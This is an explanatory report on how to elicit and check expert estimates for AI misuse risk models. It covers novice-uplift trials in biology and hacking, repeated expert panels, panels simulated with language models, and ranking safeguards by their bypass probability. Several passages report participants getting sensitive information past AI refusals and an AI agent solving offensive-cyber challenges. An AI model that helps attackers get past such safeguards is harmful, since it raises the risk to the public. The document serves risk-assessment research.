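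Superforecasters came closest to both success rates, and virologists were furthest from them, but the statistical evidence for any difference between the groups is weak. When Parry and colleagues compared virologists with everyone else, the p-values were 0.065 for the AI forecast and 0.179 for the internet forecast. When they compared superforecasters with all the specialists, the p-values were 0.239 and 0.727. All four are above the conventional significance threshold of 0.05. These were t-tests, which compare means, so they don't directly test the medians in the table.

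The researchers also drew repeated random samples from their respondents. In more than 75% of these samples, superforecasters had the lowest medians and virologists the highest. The researchers call this order robust, but it may have differed in up to a quarter of the samples.

The ranking also depends on which quantity a modeller needs. The virologists forecast the success rates worst, greatly overestimating what novices could do with or without AI, but they may have judged uplift best, and uplift is the parameter that a safeguard model uses. Their two medians imply an uplift of 1.3, which is closer to the trial's ratio than the superforecasters' 2.0 and almost the same as the pooled estimate of 1.32. This may be luck, since a ratio of two medians need not be any virologist's own estimate of uplift.

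Other evidence doesn't favour either group. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* scored forecasts that 169 superforecasters and specialists had made in 2022. On 38 questions with answers by mid-2025, the two groups were about equally accurate overall. One laboratory trial is therefore a poor reason to drop virologists from a panel, but it does support asking them separately about success with and without AI, because an expert whose baseline is 30% can't give more than a 3.3-fold uplift.

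### From laboratory success to outbreak risk

Three months after the first survey, 65 of the 77 respondents learned the trial's results and answered again. Of these, 26 lowered their estimate of the risk of a major human-caused outbreak in 2028, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Among the 15 people who had predicted the trial best (ten superforecasters, five biosecurity experts and no virologists), the median fell from 0.18% to 0.10%. They had also seen one another's forecasts, so the trial may not account for the whole change.

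Parry and colleagues also asked what respondents would conclude from a repeat of the trial with 2026 models. If 5% succeeded with only the internet and 25% with AI, a fivefold uplift, their median estimate of outbreak risk would rise from 0.3% to 0.7%. If 50% of participants succeeded, it would be 1.3%.

These answers fit a simple calculation in which novices who need laboratory skills account for a third of the 0.3% risk, and that third rises in proportion to their success rate while the rest stays constant. A fivefold uplift then gives 0.2% + 5 × 0.1% = 0.7%, and a tenfold uplift gives 1.2%. The constant part could include attacks by trained scientists and laboratory accidents, which the question counted. Respondents may have reasoned differently, but the calculation shows how someone could expect a large laboratory uplift but a much smaller change in total risk.

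Who receives the uplift also affects how much risk a safeguard can remove. If every attacker received an uplift of 5, a perfect safeguard would remove 80% of the risk. If the uplift applies only to novices, a perfect safeguard brings the risk from 0.7% back to 0.3%, a 57% reduction.

These answers seem inconsistent, though. Before the results, the median forecast was that 27% of the AI group would succeed, and the median estimate of outbreak risk was 0.3%. Yet when respondents were asked to assume that a later trial found 25% success, the median risk was 0.7%. The medians may come from different people, or respondents may think that success in 2026 would indicate faster progress. Whatever the reason, their judgement of how a laboratory result affects outbreak risk seems less settled than the trial's result.

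### The same question at a computer

Novices gained much more from AI on tasks that needed no laboratory. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave people difficult questions and programming tasks from eight biology benchmarks, allowing up to 13 hours for the longest. Ten participants without a science background alternated between working with and without AI. Another 47, who had scientific training and programming experience, typically did one task each, either with or without AI.

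With AI, accuracy rose from about 5% to over 17%. The paper describes this as "4.16× more accurate", but 4.16 is an odds ratio (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). The ratio of the two accuracy rates, about 3.4, is the figure to compare with an elicited uplift. Using 4.16 would overstate the improvement by about a fifth.

| Benchmark | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 5.1% | 27.7% |
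| Human pathogens | 10.4% | 41.3% |
| Long virology design task | 58.2% | 53.4% |

The last row is the exception among the eight. Everyone in that task received the key scientific paper, and Zhang and colleagues suspect this meant no one needed AI to find it. They also accidentally left out part of the instructions and had some trouble with refusals, so the result is hard to interpret.

AI models working alone often scored higher than the novices who were using them. Some of the difference between the two biology studies may therefore come from how people use AI, but the studies also measured different outcomes. Answering a troubleshooting question correctly is much easier than completing three laboratory tasks, any one of which can fail. A panel that estimates real uplift from benchmark results, as SaferAI's did for cyberattacks, has to judge how much of the benchmark gain would be lost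 in practice.

According to the computer study's summary, 89.6% of participants with AI reported little difficulty getting sensitive information despite safeguards, but this figure shouldn't be used as the bypass probability b in a risk model. According to the detailed results, these participants gave no indication of difficulty, which could also mean that they never mentioned the subject. Also, most benchmark questions are not requests for help with an attack.

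### Cyber trials and newer models

RAND ran a similar trial on hacking for the UK's AI Security Institute between September 2025 and January 2026. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest et al., 2026) reports that 157 participants attempted three simulated attacks from beginning to end, half of them with 2025 AI models. AI's effects on completion were generally not statistically significant, and almost nobody finished the harder attacks. On the easiest attack, completion was 18 percentage points higher with AI for novices and 5 points higher for people with technical skills.

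IT Brief New Zealand's *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (2026) reports the opposite pattern from a hacking competition with 1,078 teams, 120 of which used AI agents. Experienced teams gained a lot from using agents, while less skilled teams did worse with them. The organiser did not assign AI at random, so the teams with agents may have differed in other ways. But the disagreement matters for a risk model that separates attackers by skill, because each class needs its own uplift estimate.

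In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) gave the challenges from RAND's trial to Claude Code, a program that lets Anthropic's models carry out tasks on a computer, running newer models available in April. It solved every challenge in under an hour, for less than $20 in total, with simple instructions and a little human supervision. RAND published this result four weeks after the trial. The retest shows that the trial's low success rates no longer describe what a novice with an AI agent could do on those challenges. It doesn't give a new estimate of uplift for real attacks, because it wasn't a trial with human participants and the simulated systems had no active defenders.

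For biology, the evidence about newer models is less direct. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak et al., 2026) re-examined the Active Site participants' notebooks and conversations with AI. One task required participants to choose the right materials and method before doing any laboratory work. The original analysis counted 56 people in the AI group as having asked for the correct materials, but many had also asked for wrong ones. Only 29 went on to use a combination that could have worked, and 12 of those succeeded.

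So the success rate at the hands-on stage may have been 41%, not the 21% suggested by the raw count (12 out of 56). If correct advice had given all 60 people who requested materials the same 41% chance, about 25 of the 77 would have succeeded instead of 12. That estimate is probably too high, because people who chose correctly may also have been better in the laboratory. But Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes that misled participants, and expect that future trials could find more uplift.

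The forecasters expected little change. After learning the trial's results, their median prediction for the AI group was 7% for a repeat of the trial in 2026 and 11% for one in 2030. They had not seen the reanalysis. A repeat with current models would test both views.

### Why the trial's ratio is not the model's parameter

The toy model needs s1/s0, the uplift for real attacks. The Active Site trial measured a related quantity, but with different people and an easier task.

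| | In the trial | In the risk model | Likely effect on uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | Paid volunteers, mostly undergraduates | Attackers, some with skills or helpers | Unclear |
| Work | Separate tasks with equipment and materials supplied | Every step of an attack | Unclear |
| Time | Eight weeks | Perhaps a year or more | Unclear |
| AI | Mid-2025 chatbots | Whatever is available when the attack happens | Probably higher now |
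| Safeguards | Classifiers off | Separate parameter, b | None, if modelled correctly |

Motivated attackers would not necessarily get more uplift from AI than the trial's paid volunteers. They might practise with it for months, whereas 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image for the model to examine. But motivation also helps people who have only the internet, which raises s0 and can leave the ratio unchanged or lower it. Within the trial, people who used AI more were not significantly more likely to succeed at growing cells.

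Righetti, a senior author of the trial, writes in a 2026 post for METR, an organisation that tests AI models, that nobody yet knows whether such trials overestimate or underestimate real-world effects. He also stresses that this trial directly covers only one threat, novices doing laboratory work. Testing whether AI helps teams of specialists develop new weapons would require a different, harder trial. If specialists account for most of the risk, even a precise estimate of novice uplift would leave most of the total unmeasured.

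The last row of the table can cause an error in either direction. Active Site switched the classifiers off, so its result is a candidate for s1/s0, and the modeller can add the bypass probability separately. In RAND's trial, half of the participants with AI met refusals, and 40% of those needed three or more follow-up requests, so the measured uplift already includes some of the safeguards' effect.

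Suppose somebody ran a trial in the toy model's world with the safeguard on. Attempts would succeed with probability 0.0018 on average, compared with 0.001 without AI, so the measured uplift would be 1.8 instead of 5. A modeller who put 1.8 into the formula along with b = 0.2 would count the safeguard twice and conclude that it removes 36% of the risk, when it removes 64%.

### Updating an elicited range with a trial

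A trial should change an elicited range by an amount that depends on how closely it resembles the real situation. One way to do this is to ask the experts about the gap itself:

1. Use uplift estimates that the experts gave before they knew the trial's result.
2. Describe the trial's design and ask: "If this trial found that AI doubled success, by what factor would you expect AI to raise the success of the attackers in our model?"
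3. Divide the answer by two to get a gap factor, with a range, and multiply the trial's ratio by it.
4. Average the logarithms of the elicited uplift and the adjusted trial result, weighting each by 1 divided by its variance.
5. Show the experts the new range and ask whether they accept it.

Suppose a panel's uplift estimate has a median of 5 and a 90% range of 1.25 to 20. The trial estimate is 0.79, with a 95% interval of 0.24 to 2.62. The table shows the result for three invented views of the gap, assuming lognormal distributions and independent errors. The last column uses the median uplift and a bypass probability of 0.2.

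| View of the gap | Updated median uplift | Updated 90% range | Relative risk reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trial ignored | 5 | 1.25 to 20 | 64% |
| No gap | 1.5 | 0.7 to 3.4 | 26% |
| Factor of 1, uncertain by 3 either way | 2.1 | 0.8 to 5.9 | 42% |
| Factor of 2, uncertain by 4 either way | 3.2 | 1.1 to 9.3 | 55% |

The last row could describe a panel that thinks current models help about twice as much as those in the trial but is very unsure. The trial still lowers the panel's estimate considerably. If the panel ignored the trial, it would keep a figure that the best available experiment makes less likely. But if it replaced its estimate with the trial's ratio, it would be assuming that next year's attackers will benefit from AI as much as undergraduates did from 2025 chatbots.

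With the gap in the third row, the updated range extends a factor of 2.8 either side of its median. An unlimited number of participants would reduce that factor only to 2.4, because the uncertainty about the gap would remain. Replacing 0.79 with the pooled estimate for the core tasks also has a small effect, raising the median from 2.1 to 2.3. Trials that narrow the gap, for example by using current models or more experienced participants, would help more than repeating the same design with a larger group.

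Such trials are slow but not especially expensive. METR puts the cost of the Active Site trial at $1.9 million and says it took four people more than a year. Four new frontier models came out while it was running. Righetti suggests running a new trial about every six months and using benchmarks to cover the models released in between.

Step 1 will be difficult for biology panels from now on, because many specialists have heard about the trial. If an expert has already lowered her estimate because of it, applying the formula would count the same evidence twice. The organisers should ask her what she knew when she gave her estimate, and use the formula only if she didn't know the result. For the next trial, they can avoid the problem by recording every expert's uplift estimate and gap factor before the result is known.

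## Testing whether a second panel gives the same numbers

Researchers can correct an uplift estimate by running a trial, but they cannot run trials on most of the other parameters. They can still check whether those estimates depend on which experts they asked and how they asked them. If one panel puts a safeguard's bypass probability at 0.1 and another puts it at 0.4, at least one of them is wrong, and a company that convened only one panel would not discover the disagreement.

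### Three ways to repeat an elicitation

| What the organisers do | What a difference can reveal | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Ask the same experts again some weeks later | How much each expert's answer varies through haste or guesswork | Experts may remember their answers or have learned something new |
| Ask a new panel, using the same protocol | How much the result depends on who took part | Small panels differ by chance |
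| Ask a new panel, using a different protocol | How much the result depends on people and procedure together | The comparison can't separate the two |

The protocol here includes the briefing, the wording of the questions, the discussion and the pooling rule.

If two panels disagree, at least one of them is wrong, but they can also agree because they share the same errors. Suppose each panel has a 90% chance of being within a factor of 10 of the truth, and their errors have a correlation of 0.9 on a logarithmic scale because their members have read the same papers. Their estimates will be within a factor of 2.8 of each other 90% of the time. Someone who saw only this agreement would think the estimates much more precise than they are.

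The median superforecaster, biosecurity expert and virologist all overestimated how many novices would succeed with AI in Active Site's laboratory trial.

### Two earthquake studies of the same nuclear plants

The best-known failure of this kind concerns nuclear power plants in the eastern United States. In the 1980s, the US Geological Survey advised that an earthquake like the 1886 Charleston earthquake could happen elsewhere along the eastern seaboard. Two organisations then estimated how often strong shaking would reach each plant. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, working for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), covered 69 sites and questioned experts individually. The Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), which the electricity industry funds, had teams of geoscientists judge where earthquakes start, while EPRI's own analysts chose and weighted the models of how shaking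 weakens with distance.

The National Research Council, which advises the US government on science, later reported that the two studies ranked the sites in about the same order, but Livermore's mean estimates were consistently higher, sometimes by orders of magnitude. The medians were generally closer, although Livermore's was also well above EPRI's at two of the three sites the council used as examples. For sites with only Livermore results, the US Department of Energy (DOE) recommended dividing the median by 1.2, apparently to correct the strength of the shaking and not its frequency.

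The means differed so much because a few very high estimates dominated Livermore's mean. According to DOE's *Seismic Working Group Meeting of March 11, 1991*, that mean generally lay above the 85th percentile of Livermore's distribution. One expert's model of ground shaking accounted for many of the highest values. The expert had adapted it from measurements in the western states, and DOE reports doubts about how well it fitted recordings from the east.

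Livermore's first investigation found three technical causes of the disagreement. The studies had counted earthquakes above different minimum sizes and used different models of ground shaking, and only Livermore had corrected for local soil and rock. The National Research Council pointed out that these causes explained the different answers but not why competent analysts had chosen such different inputs. A difference in personnel could not fully explain the disagreement either, because DOE found that the studies shared some experts, whose inputs were broadly similar. DOE's working group concluded that the main difference was how the studies had elicited the experts' uncertainty.

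*Revised Livermore Seismic Hazard Estimates for Sixty-Nine Nuclear Power Plant Sites* (Sobel 1994) describes how Livermore then questioned its experts again to get better estimates of their uncertainty. In preliminary results for DOE's Savannah River Site, the mean probability of fairly strong shaking fell by a factor of about 8. The National Research Council reports that once Livermore accounted for the elicitation problem, the studies differed only by small factors.

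This is good evidence that the way experts state their uncertainty can change a result several-fold, but it doesn't show that the lower figure was right. By the time Livermore repeated its questions, the dispute was well known, and experts who knew their study was out of line may have felt some pressure to revise. EPRI's numbers were also open to doubt, because a comparison with past earthquakes, cited by DOE, suggested that some of its teams had underestimated how often earthquakes occur.

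### How the procedures changed

The NRC, DOE and EPRI jointly sponsored new guidelines for probabilistic seismic hazard analysis (PSHA), which a committee of seven specialists wrote as *Recommendations for PSHA* (1997). The committee was more cautious than the National Research Council about the cause of the discrepancy, saying that no completely satisfactory explanation had emerged. But it agreed that many of the worst pitfalls were procedural, and most of its advice is about how to run a panel.

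Livermore had treated each expert as a separate source of numbers for its analysts to combine. Under the new guidelines, experts on the most complex issues work as a team. Each first evaluates the whole range of defensible views, including those they reject, and then advises the panel's leader on how to represent the opinion of the wider technical community. Independent reviewers follow the work while the organisers can still correct mistakes. The leader may also give an outlier less weight. The sponsors wanted this option because equal weights can let one extreme expert determine the final hazard estimate.

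AI panels can adopt most of this advice, but reducing an outlier's weight is riskier for them. Seismologists could compare the disputed model with recordings of eastern earthquakes. If one expert on an AI panel expects fifty times as many attackers as the others do, the leader has no similar record to consult, and reducing that expert's weight may discount the only accurate estimate.

The committee wanted results to stay stable for five to ten years unless important new information appeared. Asking every panel to represent the same community's opinion should help, because the panels then estimate the same thing. But it makes agreement between them even weaker evidence of accuracy, since the whole community could be mistaken.

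### Repeated human panels on AI misuse

SaferAI's pilot is the closest thing to a replication in AI misuse. Its two groups followed the same procedure, but their final estimates for the hardest task averaged 72% and 38%, compared with a baseline of 25% without AI. If AI helps only with this step, a safeguard with a bypass probability of 0.2 would remove 52% of the risk under the first group's estimate and 27% under the second's.

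Two surveys seem more reassuring because both gave a median estimate of 0.3% for the risk of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028, but they were not independent. The Forecasting Research Institute ran both, Bridget Williams worked on both, and the first result was already public when Active Site approached the institute about the second survey in August 2025. Parry and colleagues don't say whether any of their 77 respondents had also taken part in the first survey, so some may have repeated their earlier estimates.

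The second survey also asked about a broader outcome, and 30 of its 77 respondents were superforecasters, while the first median came only from specialists.

Even a perfect replication would rarely match so exactly. The middle half of the second survey's answers runs from 0.005% to 1%. If those answers are spread evenly on a logarithmic scale, the 95% confidence interval for the survey's median is about 0.05% to 0.5%. The match could be due to luck, a shared anchor or a shared preference for certain round numbers.

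The two panels may disagree even though their medians match, because by the time of the second survey AI had met the condition for which the first panel gave a median estimate of 1.5%.

Before the institute surveyed the same respondents again, they had learned the trial's results and seen each other's forecasts, so any changes in their answers could reflect learning or ordinary inconsistency. An extra survey before they saw the results or forecasts would have separated the two.

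### Panels made of language models

Human panels take months to repeat, so some researchers have tried simulating them. SaferAI used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to simulate all of its experts. The simulated probabilities were close to the human panel's (within 6% on average and 15% at most), but the simulated quantities were up to 70% lower. Murray and colleagues found that the increase in total risk based on the simulated answers could be less than a tenth of that based on the human experts' answers.

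Small differences in the probabilities can't account for a gap that large. Lowering six probabilities by 6% each reduces their product by only 31%, while lowering two quantities by 70% each reduces their product by 91%, or a factor of 11. Such large differences matter less for the relative risk reduction, because the number of attempts and the harm per success often cancel out of it.

Lorenz and Fritz (2026) tested simulated panels more thoroughly in *Scalable Delphi*. Fritz also co-wrote SaferAI's study, so the test was not entirely independent. Each panel had five invented experts, all played by the same language model. For comparisons with human studies, the panel gave two rounds of estimates, and the model also played a mediator who summarised the first.

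Since nobody knows the true values of the risk parameters, Lorenz and Fritz first used questions with known answers. They hid one AI system's success rate on a hacking benchmark and asked the panel to estimate it from the other systems' results. On three benchmarks, panels using GPT-5.1 or Claude Opus 4.1 were off by 4.5 to 6.1 percentage points on average, while guessing the mean of the other systems gave errors of 12 to 20 points. The panels' estimates had correlations of 0.91 to 0.98 with the true rates.

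The highest correlations slightly overstate how well the method works. On one benchmark, BountyBench, much of the variation is between kinds of task, so guessing the average for each kind gives a correlation of 0.79. Within a single kind of task, the panels' correlation was about 0.71. The simulated experts also judged their own uncertainty poorly. Their plausible ranges contained the true value only 39% to 80% of the time, depending on the benchmark.

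Lorenz and Fritz also checked whether the estimates depended on relevant evidence. When they hid the names of the AI systems and the benchmark, the correlations on the other two benchmarks fell from above 0.9 to below zero. The language models made much larger errors when asked to recall the scores without any context, so they had not simply memorised them. The tests therefore show that language models can interpolate well between similar AI systems, which is a different task from estimating how many criminals will take up ransomware.

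Language models' estimates can be compared only with those of human experts. In SaferAI's pilot, GPT-5.1's estimates differed on average by 5 percentage points from those of the more pessimistic human group. The two human groups differed from each other by an average of 16.6 points, so GPT-5.1's estimates were on average at least 11.6 points from the other group's. Claude Opus 4.1's estimates were higher than even the more pessimistic group's.

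The simulated panels differed much more on quantities. The table shows the median final estimates for the most capable AI considered, from SaferAI's later ransomware study and from the two simulations of it.

| | Without AI | Human experts | GPT-5.1 | Claude Opus 4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of attackers | 10 | 30 | 27 | 175 |
| Attempts per attacker per year | 200 | 400 | 310 | 900 |
| Attempts per year, multiplying the medians | 2,000 | 12,000 | 8,370 | 157,500 |

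The two language models' totals differ by a factor of 19. Their written reasons don't explain the gap, since both mention limits such as law enforcement and a saturated market. Language models also don't differ from human experts in a consistent direction that a modeller could correct for, even when the same company makes them. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave lower quantities than the human experts in SaferAI's study, while Claude Opus 4.1 gave nearly six times as many attackers as the human experts in this one.

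Lorenz and Fritz used two language models to repeat a 2019 elicitation of human experts about melting ice sheets. For 2050 under high warming, both models' medians were about 65 millimetres of sea-level rise, roughly half the human median of 120. If the human experts were right, the models' agreement with each other would have been misleading. For 2300, the two models' medians differed by a factor of 2.6.

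### Why a simulated panel isn't a second panel

Five characters played by one language model all draw on the same training text. In the ransomware simulation, first estimates differed by an average of 2.4 percentage points between characters played by the same model, and by 4.8 points between models playing the same character. After the mediator's summary, the gap between characters shrank to 0.5 points, but the gap between models was still 4.4. Five characters therefore provide much less evidence than five experts, and it is safer to count each model as one opinion.

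Two different models aren't fully independent either, because their developers train them on much of the same material, including papers by the experts whose estimates the models are supposed to check. GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1 finished training before SaferAI published its estimates, but newer models may have been trained on those estimates. A newer model that matches SaferAI's panel could just be repeating them.

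One part of the ransomware simulation shows how a simulated discussion can spread a mistake. The briefing said that 30% of victims pay and that those who pay give an average of $550,000. The researchers wanted the second figure as the starting point, but four of the five characters in each panel multiplied the two figures and started from $165,000. In the Claude panel, the fifth character read the question as intended and answered $575,000, then cut its estimate to $275,000 after seeing the others' much lower answers.

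Lorenz and Fritz found the cause by reading the models' reasoning, and reworded the question. GPT-5.1's estimates then came within 6% of the human median at every level of AI capability. Lorenz and Fritz already knew the human answers when they reworded the question, so this agreement is weak evidence of accuracy. But the original question was ambiguous, and GPT-5.1's run of the ransomware study cost only $11 and took 11 minutes. Organisers could use simulated panels to find unclear questions before taking up human experts' time.

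### A replication for the bypass probability

A developer could test how reproducible an estimate of one safeguard's bypass probability is without running two complete studies:

1. Write down the question, the briefing, the pooling rule and the size of difference that would change the decision. Keep them fixed from then on.
2. Recruit 20 people who have built or tested safeguards, none of them employed by the developer. At SaferAI's acceptance rate, this would take about 95 invitations.
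3. Collect a private estimate, a range and reasons from all 20.
4. Rank the experts by their estimates, pair those next to each other, and toss a coin to send one of each pair to panel A and the other to panel B.
5. Let the panels discuss the question separately, with different facilitators, and collect second estimates.
6. Six weeks later, before any new test results appear, ask all 20 privately what share of attackers the safeguard would stop.
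7. Publish every answer from every round, without names but with the panel.

To measure how much the result depends on who takes part, a computer can divide the 20 experts' first answers into random halves thousands of times and record the gap between the two medians each time. Because the pairing in step 4 gives the real panels similar starting views, a large gap between their medians after step 5 probably comes from the discussions. SaferAI's pilot couldn't establish this because it didn't match its groups by starting views. In step 6, experts give the opposite share so that they can't repeat a number they remember. An expert whose two answers don't add up to roughly 100% has either changed their mind or was never sure.

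Two random halves of a panel, each with ten people, can have very different medians. Suppose about two-thirds of experts give odds of bypass within a factor of 3.3 of the median. Two random panels could then have median probabilities of 0.10 and 0.29 by chance alone. With an uplift of 5, the safeguard would remove 72% of the risk based on the first median and 57% based on the second. A company that requires a 60% reduction would release its AI model in the first case and hold it back in the second. If the first answers are this widely spread, the company needs more experts or more red-teaming before it relies on either median.

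Splitting the panel doesn't test the protocol, which seems to have caused much of the trouble in the earthquake studies. To test the protocol as well, the developer could give a second team of organisers only the definition of the bypass probability and the evidence about the safeguard, and let them recruit their own experts and write their own briefing and questions.

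## Using the numbers to rank safeguards

Two panels can give very different bypass probabilities for the same safeguard and still agree that it is better than an alternative. If a developer can afford only one of the two safeguards, it may only need to know which is better. Experts can often judge this more accurately than they can estimate either safeguard's effect, because many of their errors apply equally to both.

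### Why overlapping ranges can hide a clear order

Suppose an expert puts the bypass probability at 0.1 for safeguard A and 0.3 for safeguard B. With the toy model's other values, A prevents 720 expected deaths a year and B prevents 560. She is sure of both bypass probabilities, but she knows the number of attempts only to within a factor of 10 either way. Her 90% range is 72 to 7,200 deaths for A and 56 to 5,600 for B. The ranges overlap almost completely, but she has no doubt that A is better. If there are ten times as many attempts as she thinks, both safeguards prevent ten times as many deaths, so the number of attempts cancels when she compares them, as it does in a relative reduction.

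A modeller can lose this information by drawing the number of attempts separately for each safeguard. If the expert's distribution is lognormal, A then comes out ahead in only 55% of simulation runs, which makes the ranking look little better than chance.

In practice, she will also be unsure about the bypass probabilities. In the toy model, A removes more harm whenever its bypass probability is lower. If her log-odds for the two safeguards have normal distributions with the same standard deviation σ and a correlation of ρ, then

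P(A removes more than B) = Φ(d / (σ × √(2 × (1 − ρ))))

where d is the gap between the two median log-odds and Φ is the area under the standard normal curve up to a given point. Suppose each 90% range allows for odds four times higher or lower than the median. A's bypass probability could then be anywhere from 0.03 to 0.31, and B's from 0.10 to 0.63. Although these ranges overlap, she should be 87% sure that A is better if her errors are independent, and 96% sure if they have a correlation of 0.6. Some correlation is likely, because if attackers are more skilled than she thinks, both safeguards will let more of them through.

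Errors cancel less well when the safeguards stop different people. If A mainly stops individuals and B mainly stops organised groups, an expert who overestimates the harm from groups will overrate B.

### Comparing the safeguards within each expert's answers

The formula covers only a simple case, but a simulation can make the same comparison in any model:

1. Draw one value from an expert's curves for every parameter that the safeguards share, such as attempts and harm given success.
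2. Draw the two bypass probabilities together, using the expert's answers about how they depend on each other.
3. Calculate the harm that each safeguard removes and record which removes more.
4. Repeat this thousands of times. The share of runs in which A removes more is that expert's probability that A is better.
5. Do the same for every other expert and publish the probabilities side by side.

If the modeller combines different specialists' answers, the same combination should go into both safeguards' results.

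An average of the experts' probabilities hides how much they disagree. A panel whose members are 95%, 90% and 20% sure that A is better has the same average, 68%, as a panel whose members are all 68% sure. The expert who answered 20% may know something the others don't, and the organisers should find out what it is.

### When the majority and the average disagree

The table gives the harm that each safeguard removes, in arbitrary units, according to two invented panels.

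| | Panel 1: A | Panel 1: B | Panel 2: A | Panel 2: B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert 1 | 5 | 2 | 5 | 2 |
| Expert 2 | 50 | 30 | 50 | 30 |
| Expert 3 | 1,000 | 400 | 400 | 1,000 |
| Mean | 352 | 144 | 152 | 344 |
| Median | 50 | 30 | 50 | 30 |
| Geometric mean | 63 | 29 | 46 | 39 |

In panel 1, the experts' estimates for each safeguard differ 200-fold, but all three experts think A removes 1.7 to 2.5 times as much harm as B. Comparing every estimate for A with every estimate for B, regardless of who gave them, would hide this agreement, because A is ahead in only six of the nine pairs.

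In panel 2, two of the three experts prefer A, which also ranks higher by the median and the geometric mean, but B ranks higher by the mean. Experts 1 and 2 think A removes 3 and 20 units more than B, respectively, while expert 3 thinks it removes 600 fewer. If each expert is equally likely to be right, B is the better choice for someone who wants to minimise expected harm. Choosing B by mistake would remove at most 20 fewer units than choosing A, whereas the loss from choosing A by mistake would be 600 units. With experts 1 and 2 weighted equally, A would be the better choice only if expert 3 had less than about 2% of the total weight.

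That argument relies on the size of expert 3's estimates. If he has overestimated both figures by the same factor of more than about 26, the corrected mean favours A. An error that large is quite possible in an estimate that depends on the number of attackers and the harm they do. The mean also gives expert 3 the most influence because he thinks the risk is large, which doesn't make him a better judge of safeguards.

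The organisers should therefore ask expert 3 why his order differs. He may think that organised groups cause most of the harm and that only B stops them. The disagreement would then be about attackers, and people who study them could help to resolve it. Until then, the organisers should report that the panel has not established an order.

### Conditions for a defensible ranking

The organisers need to ask experts about each safeguard separately. If they ask only about a package of safeguards, they can't tell from the answers how much of the effect comes from each one.

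They also need to specify which safeguards are already in place. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that current techniques for managing AI risk have flaws but that layering them can give much stronger protection. A developer adding a layer needs to know how much each candidate would add to the existing safeguards, and ranking candidates this way can give a different order from ranking them on their own. Suppose that out of 100 attackers, A alone would stop 80, B alone would stop 70, and the developer's existing filter stops 75. If A would stop only 5 of the remaining 25 because it catches mostly the same attackers as the filter, while B would stop 15, B is the better addition.

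Experts should also assess both safeguards against the same scenario and baseline. If they compare A with an unprotected model and B with a model that already refuses harmful requests, B will seem less effective than it is. The calculation should include any important dependences, such as the one between attackers' skill and their chance of getting past a safeguard.

The ranking should stay the same under other reasonable pooling rules and after removing any one expert. Panel 1's ranking passes both tests, while Panel 2's fails both. Switching from the mean to the median doesn't make Panel 2's ranking stable, because removing expert 1 or expert 2 makes the median favour B.

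Finally, the organisers should decide in advance how small a difference counts as a tie. For example, they might treat any gap under 5 percentage points in relative risk reduction as a tie. With an uplift of 5, bypass probabilities of 0.10 and 0.15 give reductions of 72% and 68%, so the two safeguards would tie and the developer could choose the cheaper one.

### What the published studies can rank

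The AI studies discussed so far mostly do not meet the condition that each safeguard get its own question. In its summary of the biorisk survey, the Forecasting Research Institute reports only the combined effect of model safeguards and DNA screening. Saeri and colleagues asked about a single, loosely defined bundle of "pragmatic mitigations".

The worm survey comes closer to meeting the conditions, because the same respondents compared two release policies with the same baseline, open release without safeguards. But each policy combines several measures. The proprietary policy, for example, includes both refusals and security against theft of the model's weights. Halstead and Righetti report that respondents reached no clear consensus on which policy would reduce risk most. They attribute this to uncertainty about whether AI will help attackers or defenders more, since refusals also hamper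 people who look for flaws to fix.

The answers varied widely, but as in panel 1, respondents could have disagreed about the size of both effects while mostly preferring the same policy. Comparing each respondent's two answers would show whether most preferred the same one.

Which policy ranks higher may also depend on the period over which they are compared. Suppose the early-access policy removes 60% of the monthly risk during its four months of safeguards and 20% afterwards, because defenders have fixed some flaws, while the proprietary policy removes 50% throughout. Early access then removes more total risk over five months but less over six. Halstead and Righetti argue that developers setting capability thresholds should consider costs over roughly 6 to 12 months, but a developer with a shorter horizon could reverse the ranking while accepting the same estimates.

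Experts assessed measures in more detail in two other studies. *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI* (Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar, 2026) describes a three-round Delphi study in which 24 US-based experts evaluated 11 categories of legal and policy measures, so the results can't help a developer choose between a classifier and identity checks. *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues, 2024) reports a survey of 76 experts on how effective they thought different mitigations were. Perceived effectiveness can help a developer draw up a shortlist, but without an estimate of the harm removed, it can't show how much more effective one measure is than another.

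Overlapping ranges can also be misleading when ranking risks. Saeri and colleagues give 95% confidence intervals for the chance of catastrophe, which are 16.9% to 26.4% for dangerous capabilities and 12.0% to 21.6% for competitive dynamics. The intervals overlap, but the experts who rated both risks might still agree on which is greater. Other researchers could check this with the study's published data.

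### What the researchers advise

Murray and colleagues at SaferAI do not currently recommend using the exact numbers from their nine cyber models for decisions. They think the results can be useful for "relative and directional analysis", such as deciding which risks to tackle first.

This advice makes sense when the things being compared share the same errors, which isn't always true of SaferAI's models. For example, Murray and colleagues calculate how much each factor contributes to the increase in risk from AI. In a model that multiplies its factors, each contribution is proportional to the logarithm of the multiple by which AI raises that factor. If AI doubled the number of attackers and quadrupled their chance of success, a third of the increase would come from the number of attackers and two-thirds from their chance of success. No factor dominated across the nine models. But the simulated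 experts' overly narrow ranges lowered some factors' means much more than others', so the error doesn't cancel and could change which factor appears to matter most.

Murray and colleagues left the bypass probability out of the models because current AI systems are still prone to jailbreaking, but they expect this probability to matter more as safeguards improve. Until someone estimates it for each safeguard, readers can use the models to help identify which kinds of attack deserve attention, but not to rank safeguards.

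Other researchers give similar warnings. Halstead and Righetti describe their estimates as order-of-magnitude guides. Saeri and colleagues say their percentages summarise experts' beliefs and are not calibrated frequencies. They add that small changes to the definitions of harm could move some risks across the 10% line. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026), which applies SaferAI's method to the limits AI companies set for themselves, concludes that the evidence on biological risk is too thin to support a quantitative floor.

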